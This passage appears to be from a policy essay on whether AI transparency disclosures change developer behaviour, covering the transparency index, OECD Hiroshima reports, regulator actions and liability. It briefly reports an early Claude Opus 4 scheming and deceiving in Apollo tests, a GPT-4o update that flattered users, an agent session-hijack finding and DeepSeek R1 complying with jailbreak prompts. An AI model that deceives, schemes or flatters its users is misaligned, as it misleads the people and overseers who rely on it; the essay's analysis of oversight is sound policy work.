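Companies have published more because of the index, at least while researchers were asking. In 2024, they released new information on an average of about 17 indicators. In 2025, the average score rose by almost ten points after companies saw their draft scores and clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures. On some subjects, though, disclosure has barely improved despite three editions of bad publicity. Training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about in 2023, and it still was in 2025.

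There is much less evidence that the index changed anything besides disclosure. A company can earn a point by describing a bad practice clearly. It can even earn one by saying it doesn't know how much energy its training used, as long as it names the supplier that knows. No public record seems to show a developer delaying a model or dropping a source of training data because of a low score.

The scores suggest that business customers can get more information out of developers than consumers can. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 in 2025, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 23. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks and can ask questions before it signs a contract. Pressure from business customers can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon,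 one of the four, scored only 39. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7, a group of large, rich democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a voluntary reporting framework for it, with 39 questions on subjects such as testing, security and governance. Twenty-five reports appeared that year. OECD (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations that filed, alongside telecommunications companies, research institutions and educational institutions, including a preparatory school in South Korea. Meta and xAI didn't file that year.

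*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 reports, which ran from nine to 60 pages. Most described company-wide policies, and many didn't distinguish current practices from plans. Companies wrote about their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other figures that would show whether their precautions worked. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave the least detail and linked to documents they had already published. Nobody checked the companies' claims. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says OECD staff verify that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but not that its answers are true.

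The OECD revised the questions in 2026 and added tick-boxes to make the answers easier to compare. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) counted 31 reports filed between June and September. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) found that 26 of the organisations that filed them build or use AI agents, and that 20 reported specific ways to identify the risks. Only eight said they assess the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach as well as the model. The attack on Hugging Face shows why that wider assessment matters. These counts are more useful than the earlier essays because a customer can now ask the other 18 why they didn't report a wider assessment.

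Companies say writing the reports helped them internally. Researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations to file and published the results in an article also called *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Many said coordinating departments, agreeing on terms and clarifying who was responsible for what was as valuable as the published report. That is believable, and a company with clear responsibilities should react faster when something goes wrong. But these were volunteers describing their own work, and the article mentions no model that anyone delayed or changed as a result.

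When the researchers showed a draft scoring system to a meeting in Tokyo, several participants strongly objected. They feared that rankings would discourage companies from filing reports and encourage them to write whatever would score well. Both are real risks, but if nobody can tell a good report from a bad one, a careful developer gains little from filing.

### When an outside finding changed a release

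In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally. Anthropic published the warning and released a later version. It blamed most of the behaviour on a fault that made the early version too willing to follow harmful instructions, and said it had largely fixed this. The model changed after the warning, but Anthropic might well have made the same fix without it.

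The evidence is stronger for ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown weaknesses in it. The center could take control of a user's session about half the time by combining them with another attack. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. The center's finding almost certainly led to the fix, but didn't keep the product off the market.

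Regulators have stopped or delayed products. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. That June, Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot, Bard, after Ireland's regulator said the company hadn't given it enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard a month later, with more information and controls for users.

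Users can also force a change if they can see the problem for themselves. Before an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because other tests looked good. Users complained that the model flattered them absurdly, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Users couldn't have as easily noticed a hidden ability to help with biological weapons.

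Other findings have had little visible effect. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1 model, and it blocked none of them. DeepSeek had already published the weights, so it couldn't have recalled the model. That September, the US center tested an updated version, R1-0528, using a common method of bypassing safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The two tests differed, so they can't show whether the update was safer, but a serious weakness remained.

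It is hard to tell how typical these cases are. A developer that ignores a confidential warning has no reason to announce it, and the evaluator's contract may prevent her from doing so, so the public record probably makes outside findings look more influential than they are. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a developer that expects a strict evaluator may fix its model before she arrives, making her test appear to have changed nothing.

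Better records would help show whether disclosure changes what developers do. Before each test, the developer could tell a regulator its planned release date and which results would make it delay the release. Afterwards, the developer could report what the evaluator found and what it did in response. Developers release too few major models for a large experiment like the one with Gujarat's factories, but they update their models often, so a regulator could choose some updates at random for an extra outside test and see whether developers changed those more than the rest.

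### Whether disclosure gives developers undeserved legitimacy

A developer can admit evaluators, publish a report and gain a better reputation without changing its plans. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that transparency can be disconnected from power. If people can see misconduct but can't do anything about it, they may only become more cynical.

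The Hiroshima framework illustrates the risk. The OECD displays the names and logos of organisations that complete it. The OECD says this isn't an endorsement, but a customer who sees the list may not read the disclaimer. Bogen and colleagues warn that, without evidence of what companies actually do, people may regard the reports as a public relations exercise.

Disclosure can also take the place of stronger rules. Fung and colleagues, who generally favour disclosure, say companies sometimes support it to avoid stricter regulation. If an AI developer succeeds in this, the public gets more information but loses the protection that stricter rules would have provided, and the people affected by a model still have no say in whether it is released.

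Defenders of disclosure can reply that nobody can regulate, sue or choose a supplier sensibly without information. American banks have had to publish data on their mortgage lending since 1975. Regulators can now consider that data when a bank wants to merge with another, and even a bank that might ignore bad publicity has to take the risk of a blocked merger seriously.

Graham's *Disclosure Dilemmas* gives the example of company accounts. The US laws of 1933 and 1934 didn't at first require standard reports and left out railroads and banks. Felix Frankfurter, an adviser to President Roosevelt, called the reporting requirement "a modest first installment". Investors came to rely on the reports, accountants and rating agencies built businesses around them, and Congress strengthened the rules after successive crises. The transparency index may already have had a similar influence on regulation,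 since Wan and colleagues say the EU drew on the first edition for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

The reply is right about information in general but doesn't justify every disclosure. A signed record of failed tests could be evidence in court ten years later, but a statement that a company "takes safety seriously" never will be. A developer may also replace a model within months, while Graham warns that disclosure can take years or decades to make products safer. The public can't wait that long if a model could cause irreversible harm.

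### What gives a finding force

Purchasing is the easiest way to influence developers because it needs no new law. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the businesses that deploy models bring developers users and revenue, so together they can demand information. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and other large buyers give developers credit for good Hiroshima reports. A buyer could go further with a contract that lets it stop paying if an evaluator both sides have agreed on finds a serious fault.

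The buyers must account for enough of a developer's sales to affect its decision. Suppose a model would earn $500 million a month and a repair would delay its release by a month. The developer has a financial reason to wait only if releasing the faulty version would lose it more than $500 million. Losing 5% of its sales for a year would cost it $300 million, so it would need to lose closer to 10%, or $600 million. Buyers also mostly protect themselves, and few would pay more to reduce a risk to strangers.

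**Liability** can make a developer pay for harm to those strangers. A published warning makes it harder for the developer to argue in court that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. No transparency score has cost a developer anything like that. But lawsuits also encourage secrecy. Wan and colleagues think that copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data, and that fear of being sued may explain why they publish so little about risks. Courts or legislators could reduce this problem by treating a developer that finds and repairs a fault much more leniently than one that finds it and does nothing.

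Insurance could give developers a reason to act on a finding before anyone is harmed, because an insurer could refuse to cover a model that had failed an agreed test. The developer would then have to repair the model or bear the whole risk itself. This threat also depends on developers being liable for harm, and even the largest insurer could not pay for a true catastrophe.

**A right to halt a release** depends least on what customers know or want. A regulator has to receive and understand the finding, but buyers don't, and the regulator's order also protects people who never use the model. The Italian and Irish cases show that even very large companies comply when a regulator can keep them out of a market. For catastrophic risks, this right is the most important mechanism because compensation comes too late.

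The power to halt a model is also the easiest to misuse, and even an honest regulator might block a safe medical model because of a poor test. The law should therefore say which findings justify a halt, require the regulator to give reasons, and let the developer appeal quickly to a court. It should also let the regulator halt a model's use inside the developer's own company.
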